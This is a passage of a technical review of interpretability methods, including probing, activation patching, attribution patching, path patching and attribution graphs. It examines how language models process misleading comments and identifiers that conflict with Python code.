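| HumanEval+ → HumanEval+ | Parametric knowledge | 31.3 | 31.8 | 26.1 |
| | Note in the prompt | 16.3 | 17.1 | 10.5 |
| MBPP+ → MBPP+ | Parametric knowledge | 0.0 | 41.2 | 20.0 |
| | Note in the prompt | 23.9 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Factual questions → code | Parametric knowledge | 4.4 | 10.0 | 25.0 |
| | Note in the prompt | 2.3 | 1.2 | 9.2 |

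HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are the two sets of Python problems. The highest rate, 41.2%, is probably 7 successes out of 17, because few responses were non-parametric to begin with.

The paper's abstract describes a 12.6% improvement over a random baseline. In the results, 12.6% is the 8B model's overall success rate when steered with the probe from the factual questions, and no random baseline appears beside it. A baseline is especially important here because a response counts as following a deprecation note whenever the old function is absent, so steering that merely damages the code could count as a success. These results show that steering changed some outputs, but not that it acted on a representation of conflict.

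### Contradictions within a text

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, studied conflicts between pieces of natural-language context. Their 5,781 samples contain no programming tasks and cover six kinds of conflict. Three require a single correct answer: misinformation, conflicting chains of reasoning, and sources that describe different times. The other three require a balanced summary: opposing opinions, different levels of detail, and different people or things with the same name.

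The researchers paired each conflicting prompt with a consistent version and trained a logistic probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B to tell the two apart. They call the probe's weights a concept vector, meaning a direction that represents conflict. AUC passed 0.85 in the middle to late layers for most kinds of conflict. Conflicts about time and about shared names became detectable earliest, while misinformation and clashing reasoning became detectable later. Detection of opposing opinions peaked in the middle layers and then declined. Detection of different levels of detail was high in the early and late layers and lower between them. GPT-OSS-20B, a model from a different family, showed similar patterns.

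A probe's ability to detect a conflict did not mean that the model answered correctly. Llama 3.1 8B gave the right answer in only 19.5% of the conflicts over time, 24.8% of those over reasoning and 27.5% of those over misinformation. Accuracy was lowest for conflicts over time, even though they were among the first that the probes could detect. Some of the errors may come from questions that would be hard without any conflict, so the gap between detection and accuracy doesn't measure how much information about the conflict the model fails to use.

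The probes may also have detected prompt length or the number of sources rather than conflict. Yang and colleagues mostly made the consistent versions by removing evidence, for instance by keeping only the sources about one of two people with the same name, so those prompts are likely to be shorter and have fewer sources. Length doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the same removal rule applied to news articles that differ only in emphasis, and detection there stayed near chance. Detection was reliably high for opinions that openly contradict each other. The probes thus seem to depend on explicit disagreement in the wording, which is absent when code for even numbers is labeled "odd" in a comment.

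Changing the hidden states did improve the model's answers, but along a direction calculated without the conflict probes. When the prompt contained several sources, the hidden state was closest to the one that the first source produced alone. The researchers calculated a steering vector from the states for separate and combined sources, and steering away from this preference raised accuracy on temporal conflicts from 19.5% to 38.7%.

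### Removing prompt length

Prompt length is one covariate, a property that varies with the label and can stand in for it. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) measured how much of a probe's performance prompt length could explain. The probe read Qwen3-4B's hidden state at the last prompt token, before the model had written any code, and predicted whether the model's solution would pass the tests. Across 444 programming problems, the probe's AUC was 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, presumably because longer descriptions tend to come with harder problems.

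To remove the effect of prompt length, Di Cicco fitted a straight line that predicts each of the 2,560 entries in the hidden state from the number of prompt tokens, then subtracted the prediction. A probe trained on what remained still reached 0.842. Because a straight line can miss non-linear effects, Di Cicco also tried three non-linear models that used only length, and none scored above 0.657. These models tested only length as a predictor, so the hidden states might still contain length in a non-linear form.

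Difficulty is a more serious alternative explanation. The problems ranged from easy to hard, so a state that reflects only how hard a problem looks would also predict success, and controlling for length doesn't rule this out. Similarly, if misleading comments are longer, rarer or more oddly phrased than accurate ones, a conflict probe could be detecting those differences instead of the conflict.

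Testing many layers and reporting the best one exaggerates accuracy, since some layers do well by luck. To avoid this, Di Cicco chose the layer using only the training data, tested it once on separate problems, and repeated this for 50 random splits. Layer 30 was chosen most often, but in only 16 of the 50 splits, and average validation AUC differed by at most 0.005 across layers 29 to 36. A peak in such a flat curve is almost no evidence of where the model represents the conflict, and the study didn't examine the first 28 layers.

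### Matching the prompts

Researchers can build pairs of prompts that differ only in the property of interest, instead of removing covariates afterwards. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this for code correctness. They subtracted the average hidden state for incorrect programs from the average for correct ones, and scored new programs by how far they lay along the resulting direction. In ordinary data, correct and incorrect programs may also differ in variable names, length and algorithm. For the matched data, they introduced one small bug into each correct program, such as replacing `+` with `-`.

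On BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks that use external libraries, the matched direction reached 83.3% on new matched pairs. But when used to pick the correct program from four independent attempts at a task, it succeeded only 19.6% of the time, below the 25% expected by chance. A direction built from ordinary failed attempts succeeded 56.7% of the time. Part of the problem was that the best layer for matched pairs wasn't the best for independent attempts. Choosing the layer on the benchmark itself raised the matched direction's success rate from 19.6% to 32.9%. On HumanEval, a set of simpler problems, the loss was much smaller, at 47.6% against 52.8%.

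Matching therefore makes it clearer what a probe has learned, but the result may apply only to similar pairs. A probe trained on one-word edits to comments could identify such edits perfectly and still fail on the outdated comments found in real software. A probe's accuracy can also depend on the wording around the program. One group of directions was fitted with prompts that asked about correctness. These directions scored 63–69% on BigCodeBench when the test prompts also asked about correctness, but 37–55% when the prompts presented only the task and the code.

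Real bug fixes provide naturally occurring matched pairs of code. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, trained probes on vulnerable Python functions and their repaired versions, covering four types of weakness. No project appeared in both the training and test data, so the probes could not benefit from having seen related code. The main test used 147 real vulnerabilities of types not used in training. Across five models, the probes scored the vulnerable function above its repaired version in 61–67% of pairs, where chance is 50%.

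When Wiryadi asked the same models whether each function was vulnerable, they wrote the same word for both versions in 72–97% of pairs. The probabilities contained more information than the words. With the best prompt for each model, the vulnerable version had the higher probability of "yes" in 45–58% of pairs. The probes did better in every model, but their lead over step-by-step prompting was statistically significant in only one. Much of the apparent gap between a model's representations and its answers therefore comes from reducing a probability to a single word.

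These probes can't show where in the function the signal lies, because each one combined the states at many tokens by taking maximum values, which discards the tokens' positions. The best layer varied from layer 7 in a 33-billion-parameter model to layer 21 in two other models.

### Information that isn't linear

A linear probe can also miss information that is present in the hidden states. *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (Anand, Verma and colleagues, 2024) criticized earlier studies of code models for assuming that a linear probe was enough. It examined models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters, which are old and small by current standards, and tested whether pairs of hidden states revealed relations between tokens, such as whether one variable's value comes from another.

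Their method, DirectProbe, groups the states into clusters that each correspond to one label. If the information is linear, the number of clusters should equal the number of labels. For three kinds of data-flow relation, GraphCodeBERT's states needed seven clusters, and most other models' needed four to six. Anand and colleagues concluded that models encode syntax and data flow non-linearly, but several models needed exactly five clusters for five labels when the task was to predict the distance between a keyword and a variable in the program's syntax tree. The types in *TypeProbe* were also easy to read linearly, so whether the encoding is linear seems to depend on the property.

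Using a non-linear probe to detect a conflict changes what success would mean, because the probe could find a disagreement that the model never computed. If a state records the comment and the code separately, the probe can compare them itself. A control task with random labels wouldn't expose this, because the probe would be calculating a real property of the prompt, not memorising examples.

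## How does activation patching find the layers and tokens that matter?

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information that probes find, which probes can't show. It swaps hidden states between runs and measures how much the output changes.

The method needs two prompts with the same number of tokens, so that every state has a counterpart in the other run. The "odd" and "even" versions of `compute` will do, with the body `return n % 2 == 0` and the final line `assert compute(4) ==` in both. To find out where the comment influences the answer, a researcher does the following:

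1. Run the model on the "odd" prompt and save the hidden state at every layer and position. This is the source run.
2. Run the model on the "even" prompt and record the logits for `True` and `False`. This is the destination run.
3. Start the "even" prompt again, but when the computation reaches, say, layer 14 at the token `0`, replace the state there with the saved one from the source run.
4. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual, and record the two logits again.
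5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other layer and token.

Replacing the hidden state at `0` can affect only later layers, at that token and the ones after it. The full grid takes one patched run for each hidden state, but the researcher can skip the tokens before `odd` because their states are identical in both runs. The researcher then repeats the process in the other direction, copying states from the "even" run into the "odd" run.

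Abdelsalam and colleagues treat neighbouring changed tokens as a single unit, so that no patch replaces only part of an edited phrase.

### Scoring a patch

The score starts from the margin m, the logit of the source answer minus the logit of the destination answer. Here the source answer is `False`, which the "odd" comment suggests, and the destination answer is `True`. The recovery score is

R = (m_patched − m_dest) / (m_source − m_dest)

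Take some invented numbers. In the source run `False` leads by 2.0, so m_source = 2.0. In the destination run `True` leads by 1.5, so m_dest = −1.5. After the patch, `False` leads by 0.32. Then

R = (0.32 + 1.5) / (2.0 + 1.5) = 1.82 / 3.5 = 0.52

Patching this one state reproduces about half of the difference between the runs. A score of 0 means the patch did not change the margin, and 1 means the margin moved to its source value. A score is negative when the patch pushes the output away from the source answer, and above 1 when it pushes the margin past its source value.

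We can't tell from R alone whether the answer changed. With these margins, the answer flips to `False` once R passes 0.43. If the margins had been 0.5 and −3.0, the gap would still be 3.5, but the answer wouldn't flip until R passed 0.86. If the model answers `True` in both runs, R can reach 1 without any change in the answer.

The score also becomes unreliable when the two runs barely differ. Suppose the comment has almost no influence, with m_source = −1.46 and m_dest = −1.50. A patch that raises the margin by only 0.03 then gets R = 0.75, while the same shift in the first example would score less than 0.01. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) warns about the same problem, and for its main results replaces R with a simpler check of whether the patched model still ranks the right candidate above the wrong one. Abdelsalam and colleagues require a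 gap of at least 0.10 logits between the runs and ignore sites where R is below 0.3. These thresholds are lenient, because at the minimum gap a shift of 0.03 logits counts, and it changes a probability by less than one percentage point. They also tried minimum gaps of 0.05 and 0.25.

### What the set-up guarantees

Some scores follow from the design and would be the same for any model. Before the first layer, the two prompts differ only in the vector for `odd` or `even`. Replacing that vector turns the destination prompt into the source prompt, so R is exactly 1. After the last layer, the model computes the logits from the state at the final `==` alone, so replacing that state also gives exactly 1. Most of the other values at the edges of the grid are fixed too:

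| Point in the model | Tokens before `odd` | `odd` | Tokens in between, such as `0` | Final `==` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the last layer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Between layers | 0 | measured | measured | measured |
| Before the first layer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the prompts differ in two separate places, the researcher has to patch both together to get the guaranteed 1 in the bottom row.

The design of a patching experiment guarantees that the edited word matters in early layers and the last token matters in late ones. The experiment can show how many layers the edited region keeps its effect for, which tokens in between carry the information, and when the readout position takes over. Abdelsalam and colleagues' median best scores of 1.01 at the edit and 1.00 at the readout position are therefore close to what the design guarantees. The carrier tokens they found in between are a real result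 because the design didn't guarantee them.

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* discusses an example from indirect object identification, a standard natural-language test. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the model should continue with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes the answer to "John". In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, the patching effect stays at the changed name until layers 7 and 8, then moves to the final token. The move is sharp, and no token in between carries the information.

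A score near 1 at the final token in layer 20 shows that the information has reached that token by layer 20. It doesn't show that layer 20 computed the information, because the state there includes everything that earlier layers added.

A patch also traces only what differs between the prompts. Both versions of `compute` test for evenness and need a Boolean answer, so the states that represent these facts are about the same in both runs, and patching them has little effect. To trace the code's side of the conflict, the researcher has to edit the code, for instance by changing `0` to `1`. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested how much the choice of edit matters in GPT-2 small. Earlier work had identified three attention heads that copy the correct name to the output. Patching missed most of these heads when Zhang and Nanda changed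 the second mention of the subject, but almost every version of the method found all three when they changed the earlier names instead.

### Choices that change the map

Instead of writing a second prompt, a researcher can add random noise to the vectors of the important tokens and see which saved states restore the original answer. Zhang and Nanda compared the two approaches in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". With noise, the effect of patching the feed-forward blocks peaked clearly around layer 16. When they swapped in another landmark, the peak nearly vanished. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a swap.

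Noise may disrupt more than the fact under study. On ordinary prompts, the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small gave the correct name 58% of their attention on average. With noise, they gave the two names 26% and 21%, so the copying mechanism had partly broken down. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens wherever possible, and on some arithmetic tasks swapping gave the sharper peak, but they don't dismiss all results from noise. Swapping also suits code conflicts because a token such as "odd" suggests a specific rival answer, which a noisy vector doesn't.

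The results also depend on how the output is measured. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. In Zhang and Nanda's factual prompts, the last token of the landmark's name had 4.33 times the total effect of the middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference. Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. If that answer's probability in the destination run is already 0.03, a patch can't lower it by more than 0.03.

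The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that only damages the model tends to make the two answers equally likely, which brings the margin to 0. In the invented example above, that gives R = 1.5 / 3.5 = 0.43, well over the 0.3 threshold, even though the patch transferred no information about "odd". Patching in the opposite direction doesn't reveal the problem, because the same damage gives 0.57 there. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest looking at each answer's logit or log-probability separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends control patches that use unrelated states. Damage is less likely when the two prompts differ by one word, but a score of 0.4 or 0.5 alone doesn't rule it out.

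Some studies patch several neighbouring layers at once. Zhang and Nanda patched windows of 3, 5 and 10 feed-forward blocks and found peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high, respectively, as those from summing the single-layer effects. Several layers may have a combined effect that none has alone, so a peak should be attributed to the whole window and not to the layer at its centre. By contrast, replacing a residual-stream state at a single layer already replaces everything that earlier layers have added at that position. Scores from neighbouring layers at one token therefore shouldn't be added up, because they mostly measure the same information as it passes through.

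These effects are graded, but a token is counted as a carrier only if its score passes a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.3, tokens that score 0.29 and 0.31 are classified differently even though their effects are nearly the same. Abdelsalam and colleagues also found similar patterns with cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.5, which is more informative than the number of carriers at any one cut-off.

### Sufficient, necessary or neither

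Copying an "odd" state into the "even" run tests whether that state is sufficient to produce the source behaviour. Copying an "even" state into the "odd" run tests whether the "odd" information at that location was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that one result doesn't imply the other, and they illustrate this with logic gates. Suppose two tokens carry the comment's meaning to the final position, and the researcher patches one of them at a time:

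| How the model combines the two tokens | "Odd" state into "even" run | "Even" state into "odd" run |
|---|---|---|
| Either token is enough for `False` (OR) | R = 1 | R = 0 |
| `False` requires both tokens (AND) | R = 0 | R = 1 |

A researcher who tested only for sufficiency would find both tokens in the OR case, and might conclude that the answer depends on each, but would find neither in the AND case. Running both directions distinguishes the two cases only if the researcher keeps the results separate. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) patches a model's judgement of whether it has become safer or riskier. It uses the same formula for R but reports the mean of the two directions, which in this example would be 0.5 for both gates.

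Backup pathways resemble the OR case, but they activate only when something else fails. In indirect object identification, when a name-copying head is removed, other heads copy the name instead. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. If the same proportion applied to a hidden state that accounts for 0.9 of the difference between two runs, replacing that state would change the output by only 0.27, below a threshold of 0.3. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a location doesn't matter.

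High scores can mislead too. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions often create states unlike any the model normally produces. In small constructed networks, such states activated pathways that are inactive in ordinary use, yet the output still seemed to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. The paper's experiments on language models tested methods that alter part of a state or reconstruct it, but not swapping whole states. The concern is smaller for whole-state swaps, because the model really did produce the state copied from the "odd" run. It still applies, because the copied state is then combined with states from the "even" run, and that combination may never occur naturally.

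Patching also can't identify the weights responsible for a behaviour. According to *Weight Patching* (2026), activation patching locates where information takes effect during a run, which may be far from the parameters that produce it.

### Estimating patches with gradients

Each patch costs a separate run of the model. That is affordable for a grid of tokens and layers, but not for every neuron or attention head at every position. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, using the gradient, or how steeply the margin changes as each entry of a state changes:

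m_patched − m_dest ≈ (h_source − h_dest) · g

Here h_source and h_dest are the states at one location in the two runs, and g is the gradient of m with respect to that state, measured in the destination run. Suppose a state has two entries that differ between the runs by 0.5 and −0.2. If their gradients are 3 and 1, the estimated shift is 0.5 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.3 logits, which gives R = 0.37 with the earlier margins.

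The method takes two ordinary forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradients for every location at once. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than exact patching for all the attention heads of GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt.

The estimate assumes that the margin keeps changing at its initial rate from one state to the other. If the gradient is close to zero at the starting point, the estimate is too, even if the full swap would change the answer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a common remedy, which is to add up gradients at several points between the two inputs. The method is known to miss components, and *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two separate causes.

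The size of the errors depends on the model and the task. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the estimates with exact patching in models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 20% for indirect object identification and 53% for factual recall. One attention head in GPT-2 small ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the estimate.

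Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to the change, and proposed adding a correction:

½ δᵀHδ, where δ = h_source − h_dest

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the gradient changes. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correction reduced the error from 20% to 8%, and applying it in five smaller steps reduced the error to under 4%. On factual recall, five steps reduced the error only from 53% to 49%.

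Nanda reports that the estimate works reasonably well for small pieces, such as the output of one attention head, but badly for whole residual-stream states. This is the main limitation for locating conflicts by layer and token, because those are the states in a layer-by-token map. It is therefore better to compute that map exactly and use the estimate only to search among smaller components.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) applied this two-step search to arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and Python code. In three Llama 3 models, they used attribution patching to choose 2,000 candidate neurons per layer, then ranked them by exact patching and kept the top 200. Some neurons ranked highly in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying these shared neurons' activations from the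 successful run fixed over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. The prompts contain no conflict, but the result shows that the search can find neurons with a large effect on a model's answers to code prompts.

### Following a path between tokens

Ordinary patching can't show whether information went from `odd` directly to the final `==` or through `0`. Path patching separates the two routes by letting a change reach only one chosen destination.

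*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which mapped indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, used a version of path patching for attention heads. The researchers ran the model on the original prompt with one head's output patched and all the other heads frozen at their original values, and saved what a chosen receiving component computed. They then ran the original prompt again, inserted only that saved value, and measured the logit difference. Because the other heads were frozen, the change can't have reached the receiving component through them. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops the technique into a general way to state and test claims about where a behaviour arises.

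On the running example, a researcher could let the "odd" information reach only the attention heads reading at the final `==`, and then only those reading at `0`. If the second route shifts the answer and the first doesn't, `0` relays the information. Testing every route takes more computation than testing every location, because there are far more routes. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports around 10,000 connections in GPT-2 small. Because there are so many, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) uses the gradient estimate to score connections as well.

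Attention weights don't give the same information as activation patching. They record how much each position draws on each earlier one, but a weight only multiplies what the earlier position contributes. A head that gives 90% of its attention to a token with a contribution of 0.1 logits adds 0.09 logits, while 10% attention to a token with a contribution of 5 logits adds 0.5. The contribution can also be negative, so strong attention to a token may lower the logit of the answer that token supports. Later layers may also cancel whatever the head adds.

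Attention weights are especially hard to interpret when the prompt contains a conflict. By the middle layers, the state at `0` can include the meaning of the comment, so strong attention from the final token to `0` doesn't mean that the model is following the code. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) divides interpretability methods into observational ones, which read internal states, and interventional ones, which change them and measure the effect. Attention weights are observational, so they can suggest which heads to patch, but patching is still needed to measure the effect of those heads.

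### Attribution graphs on code

An attribution graph breaks a single prediction down into many small contributions and records how they feed into one another. It starts by substituting a transcoder for each feed-forward block. A transcoder is a separately trained component that approximates the block's output as a sum of features, few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable pattern. The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the output logits and error terms that cover whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. The strength of the connection from feature i to a later feature j is

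w = a_i × (v_j · J v_i)

where a_i is how active feature i is, v_i is the direction it adds to the residual stream, v_j is the direction that feature j responds to, and J describes how the layers in between transform the signal.

He, Zhao and colleagues (*CodeCircuit*, 2026) applied this to code that Gemma 2 2B, a small model, had written for basic programming problems in Python, Java and C++. They built a graph for each line, summarised it with statistics such as its density and the share of influence from error terms, and trained a classifier to predict whether the line was correct. GPT-4o supplied the labels. The classifier's AUC was 0.80 for Python, 0.68 for Java and 0.72 for C++, while measures based on the model's confidence mostly scored between 0.5 and 0.6.

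He and colleagues conclude that the signals are shared across programming languages, but the transfer results are weak. A classifier trained on Java reached only 0.55 on Python, and one trained on C++ reached 0.53. They also didn't test a linear probe on the same hidden states, so it isn't clear how much the graphs add beyond that simpler method.

They also used the graphs to choose an intervention. In a binary search function, the model had written `high = mid`, which can cause an infinite loop, instead of the correct `high = mid - 1`. They used the graph to identify a feature in the middle layers, and setting it to zero made the model write the correct line. This shows that the feature mattered for that bug, but individual cases can't show how often the method would work.

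*CodeCircuit* studies errors in generated code, not conflicts within a prompt, but researchers could build the same graphs for the "odd" and "even" versions of `compute` and see which features differ. The graphs couldn't explain why the final token attended to the comment or to the code, because they treat attention as fixed at its values from the original run.

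## Where does a misleading comment or name act inside the model?

Abdelsalam and colleagues did the most direct study of this question. They used 45 triplets of short functions, each containing an aligned version, a version with an altered cue and a version with altered code. The versions in a triplet differ in one or two small places. The researchers patched hidden states between the aligned version and each of the two conflicting versions. The functions have meaningful identifier names, plus a comment where the names alone don't convey the intended behaviour.

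Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B are general-purpose models tuned to follow instructions. The fourth model, CodeLlama 7B Python, had extra training on code. Each model did two tasks, output prediction and unit-test generation, which involved writing three assertions about the function in the format of pytest, a Python testing tool. The models always produced the most probable next token, so random sampling did not affect the results.

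### How often the models gave the wrong answer

These are the percentages of correct answers in output prediction:

| Model | Aligned | Altered cue | Altered code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B Python | 88.9 | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4 | 64.4 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.8 | 35.6 | 33.3 |

Accuracy fell by 39.7 percentage points on average, and all eight drops were statistically significant. The researchers used McNemar's test, which counts only the snippets that a model got right in one version and wrong in the other. When the cue changed, Llama 3.1 8B had nine such snippets, and all nine went from right to wrong. But the effect size for Mistral 7B with altered code implies that 6 answers went from wrong to right, while 24 went from right to wrong.

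Answers that matched the misleading cue made up as much as 49% of the responses to conflicting prompts, and they often outnumbered the correct ones. If the conflicts had merely confused the models, more of the wrong answers would have matched neither the cue nor the code.

The size of the drop depends partly on how the researchers chose the snippets. They kept a pair only if at least one of the four models answered the aligned version correctly and gave the cue-consistent answer to the conflicting one. If every pair misled exactly one model and left the other three unaffected, this rule alone would produce an average drop of 25 points. The actual drop was 39.7 points, so many pairs misled more than one model, but this figure is not an estimate of how often misleading comments cause errors in ordinary code. In the much larger experiment by Lam and colleagues, misleading comments lowered model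 scores by 12 to 16 points.

The rule was reasonable because patching needs a difference in behaviour to trace. The researchers didn't require every model to be misled by every pair, and they checked whether the internal pattern was stable across models. The rule is therefore a bigger problem for the error rates than for the locations, although conflicts that mislead no model might produce a different internal pattern.

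### From `odd` to `0` to the last token

Abdelsalam and colleagues' published example is the even/odd function in Qwen2.5 7B. Copying hidden states from the "odd" run into the "even" run moved the model's preference towards `False` when done in early layers at `odd`, in a later band of layers at `0`, and in the final layers at the last token.

The result at `0` shows that some of the comment's information travels through `0` on its way to the last token. The token is the same in both prompts and starts with the same vector, so its state can differ between the two runs only if attention has brought in information from `odd`, either directly or through the tokens in between. The copied state can then change the answer only if later positions read from it.

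The experiment doesn't measure how much of the information takes that route, since some may go straight from `odd` to the last token. Only if the routes' contributions were additive would a recovery score of 0.5 at `0` mean that half the information passes through `0`.

It's also unclear why `0` matters. This token completes the function's test, so the model may compute the meaning of the whole expression there, with the comment influencing the result. Alternatively, tokens near the end of a line might collect information about everything before them, whatever the comment says. The article describes the carriers only as intermediate tokens in the program. Breaking them down by type, such as operators, constants, variable names and line endings, would help separate these explanations.

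### The pattern across 720 runs

The 45 triplets give two conflicting pairs each, which makes 720 runs across four models and two patching directions. The researchers found 2,640 carrier tokens in these runs. A carrier is an unchanged token between the edit and the readout position whose recovery score reaches 0.3 in at least one layer.

The mean was 3.67 carriers per run and the median was one. Abdelsalam and colleagues describe the carriers as sparse, which is true of a typical run but not of every run. Half of the runs have at most one carrier each, so the other half must average more than six. It would be useful to know which functions, models or types of cue produce the runs with many carriers.

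Runs with no carrier may also be common, because a median of one allows almost half the runs to have none. In those runs, the information could go directly from the edited word to the last token. It could also spread over several tokens that each score below 0.3, in which case patching them together would reveal an effect that patching them one at a time misses.

For each run, the researchers recorded the highest score in the edited region, at any carrier and at the readout position, and the layer where each score occurred. The table gives the medians for both tasks, with layers numbered from 0:

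| Location | Output prediction: layer | Score | Test generation: layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited region | about 2 | 1.01 | about 2 | 1.01 |
| Carriers in the prompt | 10–11 | 0.52 | 8–10 | 0.54 |
| Carriers in the test the model wrote | – | – | 11–13 | 0.54 |
| Readout position | 23–26 | 1.00 | 27 or 31 (last) | 1.00 |

Patching in both directions gave similar scores, similar numbers of carriers and the same order of layers. This makes it less likely that the carriers are an artefact of testing only whether a state is sufficient to change the answer. These are overall results, though, so an individual token could still have a strong effect in one direction and a weak one in the other.

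The carriers' median score of 0.52 is biased upward. A token must score at least 0.3 to count as a carrier, so the median could not have been lower than that, and taking the highest score over many tokens and layers raises it further. The readout position is a single token, so the carriers had far more chances to produce a high score, yet they still scored much lower than it did. The difference between carriers and the other two locations is therefore real, even if 0.52 overstates what a typical carrier contributes.

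### When the model writes its own test

In output prediction, the prompt determines the question. In test generation, the model chooses an input for the function and then writes the value it expects. The percentages of assertions that passed when run against the actual code were:

| Model | Aligned | Altered cue | Altered code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B Python | 81.5 | 49.6 | 37.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.6 | 71.1 | 48.5 |
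| Mistral 7B | 77.8 | 50.7 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.0 | 62.5 | 52.7 |

Altering the code lowered the pass rate by about 40 points on average, compared with about 24 points for altering the cue. This may be because changing only the comment leaves a standard function of a kind that appeared often in the model's training. If the code changes instead, the comment and the model's training on the standard function both favour the old behaviour.

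Abdelsalam and colleagues checked each assertion against two interpretations to find out which source it followed. When a cue was altered, they compared the assertion with the code's actual behaviour and the behaviour the cue suggests. When the code was altered, they compared it with the behaviour of the new code and of the original. Depending on the model and the conflict, 18–42% of the assertions matched only the cue and 9–23% matched neither interpretation.

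Up to 15% of the assertions matched both, as a test of the earlier function using `pick(5, 5)` would. Such a test would not show a developer that the two disagree. The pass rates count these assertions as correct, so they somewhat overstate how often the models followed the code when the two disagreed.

An assertion can fail even when the test is good, because the comment may be right and the code wrong. The researchers therefore count passes and also label each assertion by whether it matches the comment or the code.

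Patching compares the logits of two candidate continuations at one position, so a whole test is too long for it. The researchers therefore cut each model-written assertion just before the expected value. For `compute`, the prompt contained the function followed by `assert compute(4) ==`, and the two candidates for the next token were `True` and `False`. The rest of the procedure is the same as in output prediction. The researchers left out assertions such as the one with `pick(5, 5)` because they provide no contrast to measure.

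After the cut, the tokens the model wrote earlier, such as `assert`, `compute` and `4`, lie between the function and the readout position, so they can also act as carriers, and some did. The original prompt contained an average of 2.35 carriers (5.3% of eligible positions), and the written test contained 1.64 (4.6%). The two percentages didn't differ significantly, so the written test probably contained fewer carriers because it was shorter.

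Abdelsalam and colleagues describe the written tokens as an additional stage, but a transformer computes its next token in the same way whether the user or the model wrote the earlier ones. The result shows that information about the edit is also present and has an effect at later positions, where the test names the function and its input. It doesn't show that the model uses a separate mechanism when it generates text.

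### Reading the layer numbers

The order of the layers is weaker evidence for a process in stages than it looks, because much of its regularity comes from the method. In output prediction, the rank-biserial correlation for the differences in depth was at least 0.958, where 1 would mean that every run showed the same order.

The design guarantees a score of 1 for the edited region at the start of the network and for the readout position at the end. It also partly determines that the carriers peak in the middle, because their score is always 0 at both ends, so any effect they have must peak in between.

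The carriers peaked at layers 10–11, roughly a third of the way through the network, though the design would also have allowed a peak at layer 20. In test generation, the design forces both groups of carriers to peak somewhere in the middle but doesn't fix their order. The carriers in the written test peaked later than those in the prompt by a median of 11% of the network's depth, or about three layers. That order was less consistent, with a correlation of 0.676, but it is better evidence of a sequence than the near-perfect figures for the two ends. It also fits the direction of information flow, because tokens in the test can attend to tokens in the function but not the reverse.

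The exact peak layer at either end means little. Suppose the readout position scored 0.70 at layer 18, 0.98 at layer 21, 1.01 at layer 24 and 1.00 at layer 27. Layer 24 would be the best by only 0.01, although most of the information had arrived by layer 18. Real scores probably form a similar plateau, since the median best score was 1.00. That may be why the readout position peaked at layers 23–26 in output prediction and at the very last layer in test generation. The first layer at which the score passes 0.5 would be a better measure of when the information arrives.

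The same reasoning applies to the peak at layer 2 in the edited region. Patching the word "odd" should keep working as long as later layers still have to read from it. The layer where its score begins to fall is therefore more informative than the layer where the score is highest, because by then other tokens have picked up most of the information.

Patching a single layer may also underestimate the carriers' effect. Suppose a researcher patches `0` at layer 10 of the "even" run. The comment in that run still contains "even", so attention in layer 11 can bring information from it back to the same position and partly undo the patch. Zhang and Nanda suspect that patching several neighbouring layers together suppresses this, though they recommend starting with single layers and using wider windows only when the individual effects are small.

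### What a carrier contains

Abdelsalam and colleagues call the information at these locations conflict-relevant. In the cue-altered pairs, the patches trace whatever changes when "even" becomes "odd". The state at `0` might record that the comment and the code disagree, or it might hold only the comment's meaning. In the second case, the model could carry that meaning through the same tokens when the comment is true.

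A fourth version of each function would help to separate these possibilities:

| | Code tests for even numbers | Code tests for odd numbers |
|---|---|---|
| **Comment has "even"** | Aligned version | Altered code |
| **Comment has "odd"** | Altered cue | Not in the dataset |

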